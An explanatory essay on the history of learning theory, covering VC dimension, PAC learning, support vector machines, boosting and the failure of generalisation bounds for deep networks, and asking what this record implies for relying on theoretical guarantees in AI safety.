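# Has learning theory changed machine learning practice, and what does the record imply for AI safety?

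## What is learning theory, and what would count as changing practice?

Learning theory is the mathematical study of when and how well a system can learn from data. Engineers give the system examples, such as labelled photographs or a large body of text, rather than writing its rules by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the system until it fits the examples. This fit is easy to check but of little use in itself. Engineers want the system to do well on inputs outside the training examples, which researchers call generalisation, and much of learning theory consists of attempts to prove when that will happen.

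The mathematics of learning theory is more than fifty years old, and researchers disagree about how much it has contributed to today's AI. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about theory, but in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* they concede that engineers still train neural networks with methods discovered largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in day-to-day practice. Their goals include rigorous foundations for AI safety work. They also want much less trial and error in setting up training runs, which would make AI more capable sooner. It is hard to judge in advance whether funding such research would mainly improve safety or capability, so it makes sense to look at what theory has done for engineers so far.

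### Errors, hypotheses and two founding results

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories such as "rain" and "no rain". Its training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new case wrong. Nobody can observe the true error directly, so engineers estimate it with a held-out test. They keep some data out of training and measure the share of it that the classifier gets wrong, which is the test error. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data.

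Such theorems require a specified hypothesis class, which is the set of all functions that the learning method could output. For a neural network, that means every function that some setting of its parameters (its adjustable numbers) can compute. The theorems also assume that the data are i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"), meaning that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independent sampling the only unverifiable assumption in his model, and everything he proves depends on it. His running example is predicting rain. The weather on different days is not quite independent, though he thinks well-separated days come close enough.

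Vapnik and Chervonenkis laid the statistical foundation of learning theory in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971), which they had drafted by 1966. They started from Bernoulli's theorem that the frequency of an event approaches its probability over many trials. Learning requires a stronger result, because a learner picks one function out of many after looking at the data, and some of those functions will look good by luck. So they asked when the frequencies of a whole class of events approach their probabilities together.

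Their answer depends on the number of ways the class can divide r data points into two groups. This number either equals 2^r for every r or grows no faster than a power of r. In the latter case, enough data will bring every frequency in the class close to its probability, whatever the distribution. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the class can divide in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is three. In *CS229 Lecture notes*, a Stanford course text, Ng derives from this the rule of thumb that the number of training examples needed is usually roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The rule has exceptions because the VC dimension equals the parameter count only for some hypothesis classes, as van Erven (2026) points out in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 7*.

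*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) added a limit on computing time. It defines a class as learnable if an algorithm can output, in a feasible (polynomial) number of steps, a program that with high probability errs on only a small share of cases. Again, this must work for any distribution. The framework became known as PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". Valiant illustrated the idea with an urn full of marbles of S types in unknown proportions. To be 99% sure of having seen types that make up at least 99% of the marbles, one needs at most 200 × (S + ln 100) draws, or about 2,900 for ten types, whatever the proportions.

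Valiant proved learnability for three fairly restricted classes of logical expressions. He also argued that if good ciphers exist, some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn.

### Why engineers test

The simplest generalisation bound covers a finite hypothesis class. Write |H| for the number of functions in the class, n for the number of training examples and δ for the probability of an unlucky sample. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

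true error − training error ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The proof starts with a single function fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, shows that the chance of its gap exceeding ε is at most e^(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of |H| functions is at most |H| times as large. Setting |H|e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula. The ln|H| term appears because the function is chosen after seeing the data, so the bound has to cover every function in H.

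The theorem also applies to a small neural network with 100,000 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, and 60,000 training examples. The computer can represent at most 2^3,200,000 different settings of the parameters, so ln|H| is about 2.2 million. Dividing by 2n = 120,000 gives about 18.5, and the square root is about 4.3. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the true error exceeds the training error by at most 430 percentage points. Error rates can't exceed 100%, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but gives no information about the network's error.

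Storing the parameters at lower precision does not shrink the gap enough. *Basics of generalization theory*, a set of Princeton University course notes, uses 8-bit parameters to illustrate a finite class, and at that precision the gap for this network is still about 2.1. To reduce it to five percentage points at 32 bits, an engineer would need roughly 440 million training examples, or a network with thirteen parameters if she kept the 60,000 examples.

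The held-out test avoids the problem. The engineer chooses one function before she opens the test data, so for this purpose the class has a single member and ln|H| is zero. The bound reduces to √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n now counts test examples, and it doesn't depend on the size of the network. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it equals √(3.0 / 20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. If the network makes 200 mistakes on the test, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that its true error is below 3.2%. A sharper inequality in Langford's tutorial lowers that to about 2.4%.

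That contrast helps explain why the field organised itself around testing. The Princeton notes acknowledge that an experimenter with held-out data can estimate the error without generalisation theory. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, writes that machine learning "turns on one simple trick", which is splitting the data into training and test sets. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best previous score on a relevant benchmark.

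One reason to use training-set bounds is that a held-out test uses up data the learner could have trained on. Langford notes that for some learning problems, training on those examples would have made a large difference to the result. He also tightens the bound by having the engineer assign each function a weight before seeing any data, with more weight for functions that have short descriptions. The bound for a function of weight P then contains ln(1/P) in place of ln|H|, so this term is small for a simple function even if the class is huge. For decision trees (classifiers that ask a series of questions about the input), a bound of this type was informative on every dataset Langford tried, and on some of the smaller ones it beat the held-out test. He adds that only a small fraction of the many published training-set bounds had proved useful on real problems. Deep networks are a harder case,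 although Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that bounds from the same family can account for their behaviour.

The Princeton notes offer another reason, more closely tied to practice, which is the hope that theory will show engineers how to design networks and training procedures that generalise well. A bound could point to a better design even if its numerical value were useless.

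### Which theory?

In the narrow sense, learning theory is the study of generalisation, or how well a trained model performs on new data. Optimisation theory covers whether a training procedure will find parameters that fit the data, and how quickly. For simple models, the two together once gave complete guarantees, covering both training and performance on new data. For deep networks, *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, finds no comprehensive account of either optimisation or generalisation. It treats generalisation as the bigger puzzle, because engineers can nearly always get a network to fit its training data.

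Deep learning science, the newest of these fields, uses theory and controlled experiments to try to explain and predict how neural networks learn. Simon and colleagues describe a shift from the older mathematical study of what is possible to a scientific effort to explain real systems, and they prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous worst-case bounds. They call the theory they expect to emerge "learning mechanics", by analogy with physics.

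Whether learning theory has changed practice depends heavily on how one defines it. If it covers only generalisation bounds, it has had little visible influence on how engineers build large models. Including optimisation theory adds the algorithms that train the models, and including deep learning science adds measured patterns that may owe more to experiment than to mathematics. The definition also matters for safety, because classical guarantees are worst-case theorems, while the most useful advice to engineers may come from average-case science. Success at predicting the average outcome of training is weak evidence that researchers will soon be able to rule out bad outcomes.

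### What counts as influence

Theory can change practice in roughly four ways:

- It can yield a new method, when someone derives an algorithm from a mathematical argument and engineers adopt it. Support vector machines, a family of classifiers prominent in the 1990s and 2000s, are the usual candidate.
- It can set a design rule, a recipe for some part of a system that engineers would have built anyway. Simon and colleagues cite recipes for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones.
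- It can explain afterwards something already in use. Their precedent is the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics and helped to motivate it. An explanation changes nothing at first, but it may pay off later: trial and error produced the aeroplane, and the aerodynamic theory that followed made better aeroplanes possible.
- It can give a guarantee that people rely on. Reliance is the demanding part. Someone has to release a system, or license it, or skip a test, on the strength of the theorem.

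This list probably misses some diffuse influence. Langford also wrote a blog post, *Use of Learning Theory*, in reply to people who told him that theory is useful only for getting papers published. He concedes that in many papers the algorithm clearly came first and the theory served to impress reviewers. In his experience, though, theory helps most in its crudest forms, for instance when deciding whether a problem calls for machine learning at all, or when choosing a simple model because there are many input features and few examples. An engineer can pick up such advice without reading a theorem, which makes theory's influence hard to trace.

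A claim that learning theory changed practice also has to show that engineers would not have done the same thing without the theorem. Held-out testing does not clearly meet this standard, even though a theorem justifies it and engineers do it. The underlying statistics go back to a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson on confidence intervals, fifty years before Valiant. And Langford complained in 2005 that many researchers who ran these tests ignored the theorem and computed their margins of error with a cruder rule, which gives a margin of zero whenever a classifier makes no mistakes on the test.

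A theorem cannot have caused a practice that came before it, so dates settle some cases. When the theorem came first, its effect depends on how soon trial and error would have led to the same practice, and that depends on how much time and money each experiment takes. An engineer who can try twenty settings in an afternoon has little use for a formula, but if a single training run takes months and a large budget, a formula that gets the setting right the first time is very useful. Often, theory will have brought a practice forward by a few years. For AI safety, it matters which kind of result came early, because one that makes training cheaper mostly adds to capabilities, while one that makes failures easier to predict could help safety more.

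### What a safety guarantee would need

A safety guarantee is a proved or statistically certified statement that a system will stay within stated limits under stated conditions. It is worth relying on only if it holds for the deployed system, for the property that matters, and under the conditions the system will encounter. The classical theorems can fail each of these requirements.

Langford's own bound for support vector machines directly covers a randomised version of the classifier, which draws a slightly different classifier for each prediction. It covers the classifier that the engineer trained and would deploy only indirectly, though he notes that the two can be made to agree almost always. A held-out test covers the trained model itself, but the result does not carry over if a developer alters the model afterwards, for example by training it further.

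These theorems limit an average error rate, which requires someone to define an error and be able to recognise one. That works for predicting rain, where errors are easy to recognise. To bound how often a model deceives its users, a tester would need a reliable way to tell whether it had done so in each case. An average error rate also counts all mistakes equally, so a model that is right 99% of the time may still do serious harm in the remaining 1%.

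The theorems' conditions may be the hardest part. The results of Vapnik and Chervonenkis and of Valiant hold for any distribution, provided that the same distribution supplies both the training examples and the cases met in use. When the two differ, which researchers call distribution shift, the proofs no longer apply. Theorems that allow for some shift need further assumptions about its form. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 10,000 ordinary questions. The margin of 1.2 percentage points holds for more questions of that kind, but it doesn't limit the error rate on questions written to make the chatbot fail.

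## Did theory produce the leading methods of the 1990s and 2000s?

The best evidence that learning theory can give engineers a new method comes from support vector machines and boosting. Both were among the most accurate classifiers of the late 1990s, and learning theorists helped invent both. Their involvement doesn't show how much the theorems mattered, because a theorist may invent a useful method for reasons that have little to do with his theorems, and engineers may adopt it only because it scores well on a test.

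### How a support vector machine works

Suppose each training example is a point labelled +1 or −1, and a straight line can separate the two groups. (With more than two inputs, the line becomes a flat surface called a hyperplane.) Usually many lines would do. A support vector machine picks the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest points on either side, and that distance is the margin. If the classifier assigns x to the positive class whenever w·x + b > 0, finding the widest margin means solving this problem:

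minimise |w|² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i

The margin is then 1/|w|. Standard optimisation software could already solve problems of this type, and there is only one solution. In *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992) counted having a single solution as an important advantage over methods whose results depend on where training starts.

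Only the points closest to the boundary, the support vectors, determine where it lies. To bound the error, one can leave out each training example in turn, train on the rest, and test the classifier on the missing example. Removing a point that isn't a support vector doesn't move the boundary, so the classifier still gets that point right. The share of mistakes is therefore at most the number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. Averaged over possible training sets, this ratio also bounds the true error, regardless of the number of input variables.

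That is useful because straight lines are too simple for most problems. One remedy is to add features computed from the original inputs, such as squares and products, and look for a hyperplane in the enlarged space. But an image of 16 × 16 pixels has 256 inputs, and there are about 10^16 products of up to seven of them, far too many to compute.

The kernel trick avoids this problem. Training and prediction need only the dot products between pairs of examples' feature vectors, and a formula can compute these without listing the features. For example, if each example has two inputs, (u·v)² equals the dot product of (u₁², √2u₁u₂, u₂²) and (v₁², √2v₁v₂, v₂²). For the seventh-degree features, the computer takes the dot product of two images' 256 pixel values, adds one, and raises the result to the seventh power.

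The classes in real data seldom separate cleanly, so Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, introduced a soft margin, which some examples are allowed to overstep. Minimising the number of training errors would be ideal, but that problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for it. Cortes and Vapnik instead penalised the distance by which examples overstep the margin. A constant, C, sets the size of the penalty, and lowering C allows more training errors in exchange for a wider margin.

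They tested the method on handwritten digits from US mail, with 7,300 examples for training and 2,000 for testing. They combined ten classifiers, one per digit, to label each image.

| Degree of products | Number of features | Support vectors per classifier | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 256 | 200 | 12.0% |
| 2 | about 33,000 | 127 | 4.7% |
| 3 | about 10^6 | 148 | 4.4% |
| 4 | about 10^9 | 165 | 4.3% |
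| 6 | about 10^14 | 185 | 4.2% |
| 7 | about 10^16 | 190 | 4.3% |

The seventh-degree classifier did about as well as the third-degree one, though it should have done very badly by the rule of thumb that the data should grow with the number of parameters. The support-vector bound on the error of each single-digit classifier was 3% or less, and the measured error was at most 1.5%. This was a rare case of a bound computed from training data alone giving a useful number for a competitive classifier.

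The bound was looser on a larger dataset from NIST, the US standards agency, with 60,000 training images. The classifier for the digit 9 had 2,765 support vectors, which gives a bound of 4.6%, but its test error was 0.63%. The ten classifiers together had an error rate of 1.1%, matching LeNet4, a neural network that its designers had refined through a series of experiments on digits. The support vector machine used no knowledge of the geometry of images, so it would have done just as well if the pixels in every image had been scrambled in the same way.

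### What VC theory contributed

Breiman, a statistician with little patience for most theoretical work, nevertheless gave theory full credit for support vector machines. He wrote in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that Vapnik's bounds on generalisation error had led to them. Guyon, one of their inventors, gives a messier account in *Data Mining History* (2016).

At Bell Labs, Guyon shared an office with Vapnik, who was promoting a margin algorithm he had invented in the 1960s. She had been working on margins herself, inspired by a 1987 paper in which two physicists, Krauth and Mézard, proposed their own optimal-margin method. Her husband, Bernhard Boser, decided to implement Vapnik's version in the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley. When the linear version worked, Vapnik suggested adding products of features. Guyon proposed using kernels, which she knew from the "potential function"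 method that Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer published in 1964. Vapnik resisted at first because those three had belonged to a rival team at his old institute in Moscow, but Boser tried kernels anyway.

Vapnik's theoretical case for the method was structural risk minimisation, which he had illustrated with zip code recognition in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. The engineer arranges hypothesis classes by increasing VC dimension. For each class, the VC bound adds the training error to a penalty that grows with the VC dimension, and the engineer picks the class with the smallest total. Cortes and Vapnik point out that hyperplanes with small |w| can have a lower VC dimension than hyperplanes in general. Widening the margin therefore reduces the penalty, while the constraints keep the training error at zero.

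That is a good reason to prefer wide margins, but it probably wasn't the original one. Cortes and Vapnik date the theory of the optimal hyperplane to 1965, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis set out structural risk minimisation in a 1974 book. According to Gammerman and Vovk (2015), Vapnik and Chervonenkis began their collaboration in autumn 1962 with non-statistical approaches to learning and brought in statistics only the following March. The bound that fitted the digit results came from the leave-one-out argument, which doesn't use the VC dimension. Boser and colleagues note that this bound is tighter than one based on the capacity of the whole class.

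VC theory justified the margin and motivated the trade-off in the soft margin, though Cortes and Vapnik chose the exact form of that trade-off because a computer could solve it. The theory had nothing to do with the kernel trick. Theory may have mattered most by giving the inventors a reason to ignore standard advice. Breiman quotes a well-regarded 1972 textbook's advice that features must be "relatively few in number", which would have ruled out the billion features the inventors tried.

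Others might well have found support vector machines without VC theory. Guyon was already comparing kernel methods with neural networks in Paris in 1989, two years after the physicists' paper, and the other ideas the method needed were in print. It would probably have arrived a few years later rather than never.

Theory had less influence on how people used the method. The user has to choose C and a kernel, and structural risk minimisation is, in principle, a way to make such choices. Cortes and Vapnik had two weeks for the NIST benchmark and time to build only one type of classifier. They chose a fourth-degree polynomial kernel because of their experience with the postal digits. If they had minimised the support-vector bound on those digits, they would have picked degree two, which made about ten more mistakes in 2,000 than the best setting. That difference is small enough to be due to chance,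 so the bound would have been a reasonable guide.

Most users relied on cross-validation instead. They split the training data into, say, five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until each part had served as the test. *A Practical Guide to Support Vector Classification* (Hsu, Chang and Lin, 2003), which accompanied a popular software package, told beginners to try a grid of values for C and the kernel setting and keep the pair with the best cross-validated score. Its example grid had 110 pairs, which takes 550 training runs with five parts, but on small datasets this took little computing time.

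Langford made the same distinction in a blog post, *The State of Tight Bounds*. He thought held-out tests and cross-validation were the best tools for judging a trained classifier, and listed a margin bound for support vector machines among those that "almost work" for designing algorithms. One practitioner replied that even a fairly tight bound can mislead. An engineer choosing a setting needs the bound to rise and fall with the true error, and the proofs don't ensure that. The practitioner also complained that people picked support vector machines because of the margin bounds, without asking whether a wide margin suited their data. If he was right, theory did influence which methods people used, mainly by serving as an endorsement.

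### Boosting

Boosting is more clearly a product of theory, because it began as a question about definitions. Valiant's framework requires a learner to reach any error rate, however low, given enough data. In the late 1980s Kearns and Valiant considered a "weak" learner, which only has to do slightly better than guessing, whatever the distribution of examples. They asked whether some problems can be learned in this weak sense but not in Valiant's original, "strong" sense.

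Schapire (1990) proved in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* that any learning method that does slightly better than guessing on every distribution of examples can be turned into one with an error as low as desired. His proof combines three classifiers by majority vote. The first is trained on the original examples, the second on a mixture of examples that the first gets right exactly half the time, and the third on examples where the first two disagree. If each has an error of at most ε on the distribution it was trained on, the majority's error is at most 3ε² − 2ε³. For example, an error of 40% falls to at most 35.2%, and repeating the construction lowers it as far as desired.

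Freund and Schapire turned the idea into a practical algorithm, AdaBoost, in 1995. It works as follows:

1. Give each of the n training examples a weight of 1/n.
2. Train a weak classifier on the weighted examples, and call its weighted error ε.
3. Give this classifier a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), so that more accurate classifiers count for more.
4. Multiply the weights of the examples it got wrong by e^α and the others by e^(−α). Then rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
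5. Return to step 2, and after T rounds classify new cases by a weighted vote.

If the first classifier has an error of 40%, α is about 0.20. The examples it got wrong gain 22% in weight, and the rest lose 18%. After rescaling, the misclassified examples carry exactly half the total weight. The same classifier would now do no better than chance, so the next one must classify the examples differently to beat chance.

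The bound on training error takes only a few lines. Write γ for the classifier's edge over guessing, ½ − ε. Before rescaling, each round shrinks the total weight by a factor of √(1 − 4γ²), which is about 0.98 here. If the final vote gets an example wrong, the multiplications must have left that example with at least its starting weight, 1/n, when the rescaling is left out. The share of such examples therefore can't exceed the total weight that remains. If every round has an edge of at least γ, this gives

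training error ≤ (1 − 4γ²)^(T/2) ≤ exp(−2γ²T)

With γ = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, the smallest training error above zero is 1/1,000. The bound falls below that once T exceeds ln(1,000)/0.02, or about 345.4, so 346 rounds are enough to fit the training set perfectly. A million examples would need only 691 rounds. But the theorem assumes that the weak learner keeps its edge after every reweighting, and this is harder in later rounds, when much of the weight is on difficult or mislabelled examples.

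Here the algorithm came out of attempts to answer the theoretical question. AdaBoost was also easy to apply because users did not need to know γ in advance.

*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) used AdaBoost to find faces in photographs. Each weak classifier compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, and AdaBoost selected a few thousand from well over 100,000 candidates. Viola and Jones arranged these in a sequence of stages, or cascade. The first stage used two features and rejected a large share of the image windows that held no face, so the system spent most of its time on promising ones. It processed 15 frames a second on an ordinary computer. The cascade was an engineering idea with no counterpart in the boosting theorem. Viola and Jones also changed AdaBoost's decision thresholds, because later stages could not recover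 a face that an earlier stage had rejected.

Statisticians developed boosting in another direction. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani showed that AdaBoost in effect minimises the sum of exp(−y·f(x)) over the training examples, where f is the weighted vote, by adding one classifier at a time. In *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001), Friedman extended this approach to any smooth measure of error by fitting each new decision tree to the gradient of that measure. With squared error, this means fitting each tree to the remaining errors. If the current model values a house £20,000 too low, the next tree learns to add back part of the difference. Friedman found by experiment that adding only a small fraction of each tree's output gave better results on new data.

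This method, gradient boosting, became a standard tool for data in tables. In *XGBoost*, Chen and Guestrin (2016) report that 17 of the 29 winning entries described on the blog of the competition site Kaggle during 2015 used their version of it. By then, practitioners had more or less stopped using the notion of a weak learner. The method descends from Schapire's theorem, but its users rely on optimisation and held-out tests.

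It is hard to know whether trial and error would have led to the same result. Engineers did learn in other ways that combining many classifiers can beat using one. Breiman's random forests, which train each decision tree with some randomness and combine the trees' votes, did not come from the weak-learning theorem. On one letter-recognition dataset, he reported an error of 12.4% for a single tree and 3.4% for a forest. Boosting achieved a similar error on the same kind of data, so without it engineers would probably have lost less accuracy than its popularity suggests.

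### Why does boosting generalise?

The theorem about training error doesn't explain why boosted classifiers do well on new data. Freund and Schapire's first bound on the true error used the VC dimension of the combined classifier, which grows with the number of rounds. It implied that boosting for too long would cause overfitting, where the classifier fits accidents of the training data. Experimenters often found the opposite. In one letter-recognition test, the training error reached zero after five rounds, but the test error fell from 8.4% at that point to 3.1% after 1,000 rounds.

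Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Lee (1998), who reported that test in *Boosting the Margin*, proposed an explanation based on margins. In boosting, an example's margin is the share of the vote for the right label minus the largest share for any wrong one. More rounds can raise the margins even after every training example is classified correctly. They proved that for two classes the true error is, up to logarithmic factors, at most the share of training examples with a margin below θ plus a term of order √(d/(nθ²)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension of the weak classifiers. This bound does not depend on the number of rounds. They acknowledged that their bounds were far too loose to predict actual error rates, so the case for the theory rested on whether it got the general pattern right.

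Breiman challenged the idea that large margins cause good generalisation. In *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* (1999), he introduced arc-gv, a variant of AdaBoost that provably maximises the smallest margin. When both algorithms used trees with the same number of leaves, arc-gv produced larger margins than AdaBoost but made more mistakes on new data in most of his tests. This result conflicts with the idea that large margins were the cause.

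Reyzin and Schapire gave a good answer seven years later in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* (2006). They reran the comparison and found that arc-gv's trees were deeper than AdaBoost's, even though they had as many leaves. The bound depends on the complexity of the weak classifiers as well as the margins, and Breiman's comparison hadn't held complexity equal. When they used the simplest possible trees, with one split each, arc-gv still had the larger minimum margin, but AdaBoost had larger margins on most examples and a lower test error. Gao and Zhou (2013) proved bounds that depend on the whole distribution of margins, including its average and variance.

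A version of the margin theory therefore survives, but it is less definite than one engineers could have used in 1998. There are also rival explanations. Wyner, Olson, Bleich and Mease (2017), for example, argue that AdaBoost, like random forests, works because averaging many classifiers that fit the data perfectly confines the damage from each mislabelled example to its immediate surroundings. By then, engineers had been using boosting for twenty years. The margin theory had suggested that arc-gv would be better than AdaBoost, but it performed worse.

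### What people thought of theory at the time

Breiman had been an academic probabilist for seven years before he became a consultant, so he knew the mathematics he was attacking. While refereeing for NIPS, the main conference on neural networks, he was struck by the growing emphasis on mathematical theory. In 1995 he published the essay *Reflections after Refereeing Papers for NIPS*. The blog post *To theory or not to theory* (2008) quotes his verdict: "Mathematical theory is not critical to development of machine learning." He wanted far fewer theorems and much more scientific inquiry and engineering.

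His essay did allow theory some uses, which a commenter on *The State of Tight Bounds* lists: comfort, when a proof arrives for something everyone knew worked; insight into why a method works; innovation, when a proven idea applies to data; suggestion, when a proven idea only indicates that something similar might work; and inquiry, meaning intelligent efforts to understand what is going on, with or without theorems. AdaBoost is a strong candidate for innovation. The VC argument for support vector machines looks more like suggestion at first and largely comfort later.

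Six years later Breiman called support vector machines a major advance that theory had produced. He still thought no theory explained why boosting worked so well on samples of realistic size, although the margin paper had been out for three years. He had titled a section of a recent paper "My kingdom for some good theory". He evidently objected to theorems from which he learned nothing about data.

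Langford defended theory on grounds that Breiman might have accepted. In *Use of Learning Theory* he concedes that the most direct applications can fail because worst-case bounds tend to be loose. He thinks theory can still make an algorithm behave roughly sensibly, with the details left to tuning. His best example is Isomap, a method for finding simple structure in data with many variables, and he credits analysis with greatly reducing the amount of data needed. He also thinks theory can make algorithms more automatic, so that non-experts can run them. Support vector machines fit that description well, since they gave repeatable results and required less of the user than neural networks did.

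The field's preference for prediction over explanation is older than either method. *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)* (Jones, 2018) traces it to the pattern recognition research of the 1950s and 1960s, much of it funded by American military and intelligence agencies. By the late 1960s, most researchers in the field treated neural networks as tools for prediction and cared little whether they resembled human thought. Some of the basic methods also date from these decades. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, credits Highleyman with arguably the first proposal to choose a classifier by minimising its training error, an approach he tried on printed and written characters.

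Vapnik reached a similar position in Moscow. Jones recounts that Vapnik contrasted the older statistics, which tried to model how nature generates the data, with a predictive approach that only looks for a function that fits the data well. He called the first realist and the second instrumentalist. VC theory suited the second because it assumes nothing about the form of the distribution. This helps explain why a field that judged everything by test scores also accepted abstract theorems, because both concern the error rate and neither requires knowing how the data arose. Twenty years after Breiman's 2001 paper, Kass looked back on it in *The Two Cultures* and objected that making prediction primary and explanation secondary mistakes one part of science for the whole.

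Yann LeCun, who built the LeNet networks in the same Bell Labs group as Vapnik and Guyon, believes that the prestige of theory did harm. He told Mitchell, in the interview series *Machine Learning*, that researchers dropped neural networks for methods whose theory was easier, even though the networks performed well, which he called "completely wrong methodologically". LeCun is not neutral, and there were practical reasons to switch. Support vector machines were easier to train, and in the benchmark on NIST digits they equalled his best single network without years of design work. Still, if he is even partly right, theory had a large effect on practice by drawing researchers away from the approach that later became dominant.

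The head of that group, Larry Jackel, made two bets with Vapnik in March 1995, each for a dinner. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why big neural networks work well on large datasets, with clear conditions and bounds. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, on the condition that he would also win if he worked it out himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody in his right mind would still be using neural networks essentially like those of 1995. Nobody had found the bounds by 2000, so Jackel lost the first bet. Vapnik lost the second, because LeCun and others were still training such networks in 2005, without such bounds.

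## Why did generalisation bounds fail for deep networks, and did engineers need them?

When Jackel lost his bet in 2000, few people outside the theory community had reason to care about the missing bounds. That changed in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet became the first model to get below 25% error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Soon engineers were routinely training networks with many more parameters than examples. By the old rule of thumb that the data should grow with the number of parameters, these networks should have been useless on new images, but they were the best image classifiers anyone had built. Theorists looked for a sense in which the networks were simpler than they appeared.

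### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether standard networks could fit data that contained nothing to learn. They took CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "aeroplane". Then they trained the same networks with the same settings as before. They expected training to fail, or at least to slow down a lot. It took only a small multiple of the usual time, and the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly:

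| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

The last column is about what guessing would give with ten classes.

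When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still reached zero training error, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks evidently learned whatever pattern was left and memorised the rest. In other runs they kept the labels and corrupted the images by shuffling the pixels in the same way for every image, shuffling each image differently, or replacing the pixels with random noise. The networks fitted all of these too. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels, although nobody had tuned its settings for that task.

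Large networks still generalised without regularisation, which textbooks would have credited with keeping them simple. Regularisation means any change to training that favours simpler models, such as weight decay, which penalises large parameters, or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Zhang and colleagues also counted data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. On CIFAR10, Inception's test accuracy was 89.1% with cropped copies and weight decay and 85.8% with neither. Regularisation mattered more on ImageNet, where removing all of it cut test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%. Data augmentation alone recovered 13 of those 18 points. Even the 59.8% reached without regularisation was far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

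Regularisation didn't reliably prevent memorisation either. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still learned 91% of its random labels. On CIFAR10, though, weight decay did stop the small AlexNet from fitting random labels.

### Why this makes the classical bounds vacuous

A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class, the number of examples and the allowed probability of an unlucky sample must hold for every distribution, including photographs with random labels. On that distribution, the small Inception network has a training error of zero and a true error of 90%, so a valid bound for its class must allow a gap of at least 90 percentage points.

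Restoring the true labels doesn't change the class, so it doesn't change the bound. The bound still allows a gap of 90 points, though the real gap is now about 14. A better proof can't lower the bound, because the class contains functions with the larger gap, and ordinary training finds them.

The same argument applies to Rademacher complexity, a more flexible alternative to the VC dimension. It measures how well the best function in a class can match random labels, averaged over many random labellings. The experiment nearly measures this directly, and the result is close to the maximum. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n examples with d inputs each. For CIFAR10 as they prepared it, that is about 102,000 parameters, and their networks had more than ten times as many.

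A bound can also take into account the training procedure, as well as the class. Hardt and Recht, who co-wrote the paper, had recently worked with Yoram Singer on a bound that used uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained model. But uniform stability doesn't depend on the labels, so it has the same value for true and random ones. The new experiment therefore ruled out their earlier result as an explanation. Any useful bound would have to depend on the data, or on the particular network that training produced.

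### Bounds that depend on the trained network

Many theorists hoped to explain generalisation with norms, which measure the overall size of a network's parameters. When a linear model has more parameters than examples, many parameter settings fit the data exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. So training seems to favour simple solutions even without an explicit penalty on the norm, much as a support vector machine favours wide margins. Zhang and colleagues found this idea incomplete even for linear models. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a smallest-norm classifier had a test error of 1.2% and a norm of about 220. Better preprocessing halved the error but raised the norm to 390.

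Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that generalisation bounds can get worse as a network gets better. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST with increasing amounts of data and computed two leading norm-based bounds each time. Ten times as much data cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but raised the bounds nearly fivefold, because the norms grew too fast for the larger sample to offset. The bounds therefore can't explain why the networks improved. The problem was less severe when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

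Nagarajan and Kolter blamed uniform convergence, the strategy behind nearly all these bounds and behind Vapnik and Chervonenkis's original work. It means proving that training error and true error are close for every function in a class at once. After the random-label experiment, the natural response was to shrink the class to the functions that training produces on real data. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed cases in which this approach fails however far one shrinks the class.

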